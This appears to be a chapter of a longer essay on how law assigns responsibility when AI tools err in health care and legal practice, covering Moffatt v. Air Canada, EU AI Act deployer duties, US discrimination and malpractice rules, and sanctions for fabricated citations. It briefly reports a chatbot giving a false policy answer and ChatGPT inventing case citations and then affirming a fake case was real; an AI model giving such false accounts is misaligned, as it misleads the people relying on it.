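An airline tried to do this in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the reduction. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

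Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

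Amo Alonso and Pavone list the case among the failures that motivate their proposal for controllable AI. A controller might well have prevented the error if its target had been the correct policy, but if the target had been wrong, the controlled model would have made the same false promise to every bereaved customer. The airline would have been just as accountable.

The ruling is narrower than it may seem. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. He didn't hold that companies are liable for every false statement a chatbot makes. Air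 Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant part, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

The woman in the hospital would have a harder time than Moffatt, who dealt with the chatbot directly and had a screenshot of its answer. She spoke only to the doctor and may not know that an assistant advised against the tests, let alone that a committee had chosen a setting.

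## What statutes require of deployers

The woman who had a heart attack at home can't ask about the assistant's part in her case unless she knows the hospital used one. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a hospital may eventually have to tell her. The Act sets separate duties for providers (its word for developers) and deployers. Most of the deployers' duties concern "high-risk" systems and were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

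| Rule in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Deployers may use sensitive data to look for bias (Article 4a) | In force since July 2026 |
| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI (Article 50) | In force since August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III (Articles 25 to 27) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
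| Duties for high-risk products such as medical devices (Articles 25 and 26) | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Formally in force, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

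If a vendor sells the first copy of a product before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to any copy, including those sold years later, unless the product's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors often replace their language models, so many products will probably lose this exemption, but a private clinic that keeps an old product could rely on it indefinitely.

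### Which medical and legal uses are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. One is through product law, which applies if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. These laws include medical device law, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment.

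A system can also be high-risk if Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, covers it. In health care, the list includes emergency patient triage, decisions on who is eligible for public health services, and the pricing of health insurance. In law, it includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A judge's clerk who asks a model whether a restriction on advertising violates free speech is therefore using it for a high-risk purpose, but a lawyer who asks the same question is not, because a law firm isn't a judicial authority. The high-risk rules also don't protect the Czech father who asks a chatbot about custody.

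The hospital's assistant is almost certainly a medical device. It is less clear whether it is also a triage system, since it advises on tests and not on who should be seen first. The classification matters because the duty to inform patients, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation apply only to uses listed in Annex III. If the assistant is high-risk only as a medical device, the AI Act gives the woman none of them.

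A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It has to document this assessment, and the authorities can ask to see it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the draft guidelines that having a doctor or judge make the final decision is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class. The draft dates from May 2026, and even the final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

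### Preventing discrimination

Discrimination law applies to hospitals regardless of what happens to the AI Act. A 2000 EU directive bans racial and ethnic discrimination in health care, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. Setting 6 made the assistant miss 35% of uninsured patients who needed tests. Insurance status isn't a protected characteristic, but if most of those patients belonged to an ethnic minority, the hospital would have to justify the setting.

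The AI Act adds little for deployers. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires a hospital that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative". The hospital must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

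A hospital that split its figures by insurance status and found the 35% would probably have to suspend the assistant, but a hospital that looked only at the average might never have a reason to. If the vendor's instructions mention only average performance, it's doubtful that the duty to monitor would require a hospital to compare results by insurance status.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. Article 4a now lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it "does not create any obligation" for them to look for it. The hospital has to show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, and it can't share the sensitive data with anyone else. The sharing restriction makes testing harder because the vendor understands the steering control, while the hospital has the patients' files. The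 vendor could still send its tests to the hospital and receive only the totals.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the strongest duty on deployers to consider particular groups. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, it applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. They must complete it before they start using a system listed in Annex III. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they might suffer, and how the deployer will respond if that harm occurs. A court would need one for a legal research model, and a public hospital would need one for a triage model. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may demand more than this minimum, whereas the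 Act fully harmonises the duties of providers.

#### American rules on discrimination

In the United States, the main federal statute is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a language model or the old kidney equation. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

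The rule is easier to apply to formulas than to language models. The 2009 kidney equation clearly has an input for race, but a language model reads whatever the doctor pastes in. A cautious hospital would assume that any clinical language model is covered, since most files give at least the patient's age and sex. But the assistant misses patients with short files even when those files mention none of the six characteristics. The general ban could still apply if most of the missed patients belonged to one protected group, although this would be harder to prove.

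In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling left the rest of the provision on tools in place. An executive order in April 2025 had already made enforcement against unintended discrimination less likely by making it a low priority for agencies. The department can also rewrite the rule, so hospitals need to check its current text. But the statute's ban would remain unless Congress changed it.

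Colorado passed the broadest state law in 2024. It requires deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including those about health care and legal services. Deployers must run a risk management programme, assess each system every year, notify people, and explain adverse decisions. The protected characteristics include limited proficiency in English, which matters for families who need an interpreter. But the law exempts some health-care recommendations that a clinician must act on before they take effect, so it might not cover the chest-pain assistant.

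In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions. The 2024 text therefore shows how a state can write such a duty, but it may not reflect what Colorado requires in December 2026. A federal executive order of December 2025 also criticised the law and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

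Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bans using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. The committee that chose setting 6 wanted fewer invented facts, so it almost certainly would not have broken this law.

Evidence of stable output wouldn't satisfy any of these duties. The European Union's amending regulation lists bias and unpredictable behaviour as separate risks of high-risk AI. A hospital whose model has an instability floor of zero has addressed part of the risk of unpredictable behaviour but has shown nothing about bias. Even under the Texas law, stability would be irrelevant, because a system can consistently carry out a discriminatory intention.

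### Telling people and explaining decisions

From December 2027, deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people will have to inform those people. A litigant would then learn that a judge had used a model to research the case. Until then, the AI Act's main disclosure rule covers chatbots that people talk to directly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments left the August 2026 date for the Act's transparency rules generally unchanged. The chatbot rule would help the Czech father, but not a patient whose doctor consults a model without the patient present.

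American states differ on this point. Under a California law in force since 2025, health-care providers must add a notice when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The woman spoke only to her doctor, so she would get no notice and probably would not find out about the AI. The Texas law requires health-care providers to disclose that they use AI in a patient's treatment, or in an emergency, to do so as soon as reasonably possible, so she would probably find out there.

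The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

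The start date of this right is uncertain. Article 86 isn't in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, nobody can use the right before then. A claimant could still argue that Annex III already lists the uses and that the amendments did not change Article 86.

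It is also unclear how much an explanation must contain. A hospital might answer that "an assistant advised against tests and the doctor agreed". This describes the system's role but leaves out setting 6 and its effect on patients with short files. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The hospital's answer would fail that standard because the woman couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong.

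According to an essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited effect alongside the similar right in EU data protection law. That right already applies, but only to solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might likewise argue that the assistant's output counts as one if the doctor follows it every time, but this argument weakens the more the doctor examines each case independently.

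A duty to tell patients about a system applies whether its output is consistent or erratic. Consistent output does make it easier to give a good explanation, because the hospital can rerun the case if it has kept its logs. The AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that deletes them after six months may be unable to rerun the case if a patient complains a year later.

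### Keeping a human in charge

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is more demanding than requiring a doctor to click "accept". If a hospital gives its doctors four minutes per patient and hides the steering setting from them, they probably lack the necessary support. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. A regulator or court will have to decide how bad working conditions can get before a deployer fails to meet the requirement.

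American state laws mostly govern particular decisions. In California, an insurer can use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional can refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. A 2025 Illinois law on therapy bans AI from making therapeutic decisions independently. These rules are clearer than the EU's general duty, but they cover fewer situations. They also leave open whether a professional who approves hundreds of recommendations a day has really made the decision.

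A hospital can't meet this duty by proving that the model gives the same answer every time, because the duty concerns the people who supervise the model. Consistent answers may even make supervision harder, since a doctor who never sees the model contradict itself may stop checking.

### When steering turns a deployer into a provider

A hospital that changes its model may take on a much heavier set of duties. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* treats a deployer as the provider in three situations:

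- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider didn't foresee in its conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose it was assessed for. Whether the hospital's change qualifies depends on what it alters and whether the vendor planned for it.

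| What the hospital does | Its likely status |
|---|---|
| Chooses setting 6 on a control whose full range the vendor assessed | Deployer |
| Adds its own steering direction to the vendor's high-risk product | Unsettled |
| Fine-tunes the vendor's high-risk product on its own patients | Unsettled, but more likely a provider |
| Downloads a general model and steers or fine-tunes it for triage | Provider |

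The last case is the clearest, because a downloaded model becomes a triage system only when the hospital gives it that purpose. A party that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider by definition, even if it is the only user, so the hospital may not need Article 25 to count as one. This applies whether the hospital steered the model, fine-tuned it or only wrote a prompt. EU device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an outside assessment, so an in-house tool might not be classed as high-risk through the product route. A triage tool would still be high-risk through Annex III.

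The second and third cases depend on whether the change affects compliance. The high-risk requirements include accuracy and robustness, and the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured suggest that steering could easily affect both. If it does, a hospital that adds its own steering direction becomes a provider. But weak steering that alters only the tone of the replies might not affect compliance, and the Act sets no threshold. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until these exist, a hospital can't be certain whether its steering makes it a provider.

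#### The separate test for models

A different test decides whether the hospital also becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model and takes on the duties of that role. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, it does if its modification uses about a third of the computation used to train the original.

Fine-tuning uses far less computation than that threshold. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion. At 500 tokens each, the 117,000 triage cases that Aljohani and colleagues used for fine-tuning would come to 58.5 million tokens, about 1/57,000 of the threshold. Computing a steering direction takes even less. A hospital can therefore be the provider of a high-risk triage system without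 being the provider of the model inside it.

#### What the original developer has to hand over

When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a statement takes on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

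Suppliers of models and components also have to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and access they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open licence. It is unclear how this would work for a hospital that downloads a model from a public website and has no contact with its developer.

These rules could also discourage deployers from making useful repairs themselves. If a hospital found that setting 6 harmed uninsured patients and wrote its own steering direction to correct this, it might become a provider, whereas it would remain a deployer if it reported the problem to the vendor and suspended the assistant. Reporting and suspending is a sensible default, since a hospital's own fix could cause new harm, but it leaves the hospital dependent on how quickly the vendor responds.

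### Should the duties fall on deployers?

The best reason to place duties on deployers is that they know things a developer can't. A hospital knows that its uninsured patients have short files, how many minutes its doctors have, and who covers the night shift when the system abstains. Law firms and courts likewise know their clients and litigants. Some harms arise only when a particular model is used in a particular workplace. The EU gave this reason when it extended the permission to process sensitive data, noting that bias can result from a deployer's own actions.

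However, deployers often can't see how the model works, what it was trained on, or when the vendor has changed it. A small practice has nobody who could interpret a steering vector. It is also wasteful for 200 hospitals to repeat a test that the vendor could run once. A deployer that finds a problem may have no remedy except to stop using the product.

The objection is right about diagnosis and repair but weaker on detection. A hospital can count missed heart attacks by insurance status, or change one line in a file and ask again, without seeing inside the model. A court could likewise repeat the name swaps of Worledge and colleagues. It would be reasonable for developers to test whatever is the same for every customer, such as the effect of short files, and for deployers to test whatever depends on their own patients or clients.

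Existing law follows this division only in part. The AI Act's rules on instructions require providers to report, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups. The department said that, under the American rule on decision support tools, it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by the hospital's size and resources, whether it had customised the tool, and what the developer had told it. This allows a small clinic to do less than a large hospital, and makes a hospital that adds its own steering responsible for more.

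In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly postponed the problem. She may be right about the paperwork, but for deployers the main weakness is that the duties are poorly targeted. If a private hospital's assistant is high-risk only as a medical device, the hospital could probably comply with Article 26 by keeping logs, training staff and following the vendor's instructions, without ever comparing missed diagnoses between groups.

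## Professional duties and liability in medicine and law

A hospital that has kept its logs and trained its staff, as the AI Act will require, can still owe damages when a patient is harmed. Doctors and lawyers also answer to courts and to their own professions, under rules much older than AI. Most of these rules require them to act as a careful professional would, whether their advice came from a textbook, a colleague or a language model.

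### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice usually claims negligence, which means proving that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation. Each side normally calls other doctors to testify about that standard, so the profession has largely set its own legal standard. *Encroachment on the Medical Profession* (Shachar, Baruch and King, 2026) describes how American doctors long controlled both who could practise and which medical choices counted as appropriate.

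The woman the hospital sent home with chest tightness could probably show easily that the doctor fell below this standard, because her symptoms called for tests whatever the assistant advised. A claim against the hospital for choosing setting 6 would be harder to win. A civil court asks whether a failure more likely than not caused the injury, so she would have to show that the setting changed the advice in her case.

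The assistant missed 35 uninsured patients at setting 6. If these include the 15 it would have missed anyway, the setting caused 20 of the 35 misses, or 57%, and each patient can argue that the setting more likely than not caused the miss in their case. If the misses had risen only to 28, the setting would have caused 13 of the 28, or 46%. None of those patients could win on the group figures alone, although the setting had harmed 13 of them. Some American courts use the same arithmetic in toxic chemical cases, requiring exposure to have more than doubled the risk. Rerunning the woman's own case at setting 0 would give better evidence, but the hospital holds the logs needed to do it.

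### Who may be liable for a harmful answer

The doctor is the most obvious defendant, but a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example in how it chooses equipment or writes its procedures. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* gives the example of a nurse whose hospital runs an AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% dies without an alert, the nurse may have done nothing wrong, but a court could examine the decision to set the threshold at 25%.

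A patient can also sue the developer under product liability law by arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on. A software developer may try to use the same defence.

Contracts can also affect who is liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In the same article, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, observes that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for the AI systems they design,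 train and deploy. The Alabama case is an exception to that trend.

There are still very few medical cases to use as a guide. Richard Anderson, who heads the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no lawsuits related to AI by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). The number of lawsuits may understate the harm, since patients who don't know about a tool can't sue over it.

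### What American doctors want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, wants developers and hospitals to bear more of the liability. In October 2026 it published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI, which it presented as a call for "clear accountability". Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the brief's central rule, which assigns accountability according to each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Under this rule, developers are accountable for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement that they "can meaningfully exercise".

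The rule's last phrase is the important one for doctors. A doctor whose screen doesn't show the steering setting would not be responsible for it, but would still be responsible for sending home a patient with obvious warning signs. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

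Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a hospital promises to cover a vendor's losses. If a jury orders the vendor to pay a patient two million dollars because it never tested its product on short files, the hospital ends up paying. Such a clause defeats the AMA's rule, because the cost falls on a party that could not have prevented the error, and the vendor has less reason to prevent the next one.

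Indemnification clauses can also require the vendor to cover the hospital. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that these clauses should expressly cover claims of algorithmic bias, but it expects that vendors may resist broad promises. A small practice has little power to negotiate. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), describes terms of service that amount to a list of checks and supervision steps the vendor expects from the clinician. Most clinicians click past these terms, and if something goes wrong, the vendor can point to a step the clinician skipped.

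In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws that would protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. According to Bettelheim's article on the proposed shield, the policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It says that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a doctor to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may have no way to check which results the system had used.

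On its own pages, the AMA puts more weight on who counts as a doctor. *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* the AMA's answer is "Not AI".

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on an August framework in which the AMA, which represents doctors, insists that they remain central to patient care. But the AMA also wants doctors shielded from some liability. A patient could fairly ask why doctors who make the final decision shouldn't be liable for it. The October brief gives a good reason, which is that final authority means little without the information to use it. The November shield is harder to defend because it could cover a doctor who accepted bad advice without thinking, as long as the tool was "used as intended". If legislators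 passed the shield but not the insurance requirement, and courts enforced licences like the one in Alabama, some injured patients would have nobody left to sue.

### Hospitals, developers and the dispute over agents

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that many systems are black boxes whose flaws are hard to find from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring duties after sale that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group would thus leave more of the monitoring to others. The hospitals' argument is weak for differences in how well a system performs across groups of patients, which a hospital can find in its own data.

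The dispute over liability is sharper for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. In most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

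This is one man's account of private negotiations, and Tanner quotes no laboratory. But he does point to a sign of change. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and he said Utah was considering shared liability. Insurance means that a company expects claims and that there will be money to pay them, but it doesn't settle who is at fault.

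### Blame for following and blame for refusing

When a doctor gets advice from an AI tool, the advice may or may not match the standard of care, it may be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it. The patient comes to harm in four of these eight combinations. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* recounts an early legal analysis of eight such scenarios, which concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care. That rule gives the following results for the four harmful combinations.

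| The AI's advice | What the doctor does | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, but wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual, but right for this patient | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual, and wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

On this analysis, doctors are safe from liability as long as they give standard care, whatever the tool recommends. The tool is legally useful only for confirming what doctors already do, and they have good reason to ignore unusual advice even when it is better. Richard Anderson similarly warned in 2026 that following an AI recommendation that departs from the current standard of care can put a doctor in legal jeopardy.

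But a jury already knows how the case ended when it decides what the standard required, and the AI's answer can influence that decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who presented mock jurors with simulated malpractice cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers compared versions in which an AI had flagged the problem with versions in which the AI had agreed with the radiologist that there was none.

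When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had missed the problem too. Bettelheim doesn't give the lower figures, so readers can't tell how much the AI's disagreement added. The cases were also simulated, whereas a real jury hears days of expert testimony. Still, the radiologist looked less negligent to these jurors when the AI had made the same mistake, even though the patient's injury was the same.

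Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, and a hypothetical case shows why they should know it. In this case, a tool flags 100 scans for a bleed, and 90 of the flags are false. A radiologist rejects all 90 false flags and five of the 10 correct ones. That is a sensible way to treat such a tool, but the jury sees only one of the five cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong.

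A radiologist can avoid this risk by ordering another scan after every flag. The 90 patients without a bleed would then be scanned again, at a cost to them and whoever pays for their care. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. His group also found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's malpractice risk, if doctors have time to do it.

Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim also found that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They say this is because people think the human operator controls the technology, a pattern Elish described as a moral crumple zone. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes the doctor's position as a "no-win" scenario, in which doctors are supposed to rely on tools whose workings they can't see and take full responsibility for the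 outcome.

#### Whether a consistent tool adds to the pressure

The mock trials varied whether the AI agreed with the radiologist, not how consistently it answered, but consistency could strengthen a patient's case. The patient's lawyer might have an expert run the same file through the hospital's assistant 100 times. If the assistant recommends tests in 55 runs, the doctor who decided against them can argue that it was a close call. If the hospital has set the assistant to return the majority answer of many runs, or always the likelier answer, it may recommend tests all 100 times. The doctor would then seem to have ignored a unanimous recommendation, even though the underlying model is just as uncertain.

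Doctors may feel the same pressure long before any trial. In the essay *Can independent medical judgment survive AI in medicine?*, the lawyer Domnick (2026) argues that the real danger of AI in medicine is that doctors lose their independent judgement when they stop challenging the algorithm. Doctors have fewer reasons to challenge a tool whose answers never contradict each other.

However, a consistent tool has consistent weaknesses, which a doctor can learn and document. A doctor who disagrees with the tool has a much better defence if they can say that the patient's file is short and the tool misses such patients than if they can cite only a feeling. This defence works only if someone has measured the weakness and told the doctor. Since the mock jurors responded to error rates, a hospital that wants its doctors to disagree with a tool when they should would do well to record the tool's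 error rate for similar patients and show how its answers split across repeated runs.

### What lawyers owe when they use a model

A client can also sue a lawyer for negligence, but in practice the rules of professional conduct apply sooner, because a state can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them even if the client has lost nothing. The American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, writes model rules that the states adapt. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it covers the main duties. State bars such as those of Texas and Oregon issued broadly similar opinions in early 2025.

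Competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but not to become an expert in AI. How much of the output the lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has compared a smaller sample of the summaries with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the other contracts.

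This rule is sensible, but like any guarantee that holds on average, it can fail for particular kinds of documents. If the sample came from large companies, the result may not hold for a tenant's badly scanned lease.

Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may type into a model. Some tools learn from what users enter, so one client's secrets could appear in an answer to another user, perhaps a colleague in the same firm who represents a different client. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the risk.

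Partners and managers have a duty to supervise how their firm uses AI. They have to set clear policies and make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained and follow those policies. The duty extends to outside services, so a firm has to vet a vendor before relying on it, much as it would an outside contractor.

The duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct any they have already made. A lawyer may ask a model whether a restriction on advertising violates free speech and use the answer as a starting point, but every case cited in the brief must exist and support the lawyer's point.

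#### Fabricated citations

Courts have enforced this last duty more visibly than any other. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but had not reread it before filing. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no lawyer should file a citation, from AI or any other source, without personally reading and verifying it.

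A federal court in Alabama had gone further that July in *Johnson v. Dunn*. One lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and two colleagues whose names were on the filings hadn't checked them. Judge Anna Manasco thought fines would not deter enough, so she publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

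In both cases the court held the lawyers responsible and paid little attention to why the model had invented the citations. Controlling the model could make invented citations rarer, but lawyers would still need to look up each case, even if the model's output were stable from run to run. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real and got the answer that it was.

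### When the court uses the model

Judges make the same mistakes. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that one side's lawyer had drafted and that relied on cases that didn't exist. An appeals court threw the order out and fined the lawyer. Later that year two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to prepare flawed rulings, which the judges had since withdrawn. Litigants generally can't sue a judge for a wrong decision and can only appeal, so their main protection is someone noticing the error in time.

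Some judges use models openly. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the appeals judge Kevin Newsom wanted to know whether a robber who points a gun at somebody has "physically restrained" them in the ordinary sense. He asked three models ten times each what the phrase means. The answers varied in wording but were similar in substance, which somewhat reassured him. Repeating the question is good practice because it measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. It doesn't show whether the answers are right, since models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

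Interim guidance from July 2025 advises US federal judges and court staff to verify AI output and warns against delegating core judicial functions. A California rule requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy that protects confidential information, requires accuracy checks, and forbids uses that unlawfully discriminate against protected groups or have a disparate impact on them. The rule doesn't cover judges when they are deciding cases, for which a separate standard offers only guidance.

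### Chatbots and unlicensed practice

The duties above bind lawyers, but many people take their legal questions to a chatbot and never see a lawyer. American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, and practising law generally includes advising someone on their particular situation. Someone without a licence can usually explain how custody law works, but may not be allowed to tell a father what to file next week.

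In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. It alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim that she had already settled. OpenAI disputes this. An earlier case against DoNotPay, which advertised itself as a "robot lawyer", relied on consumer protection law instead. The Federal Trade Commission found that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Its final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay 193,000 dollars and to stop claiming that its chatbot performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

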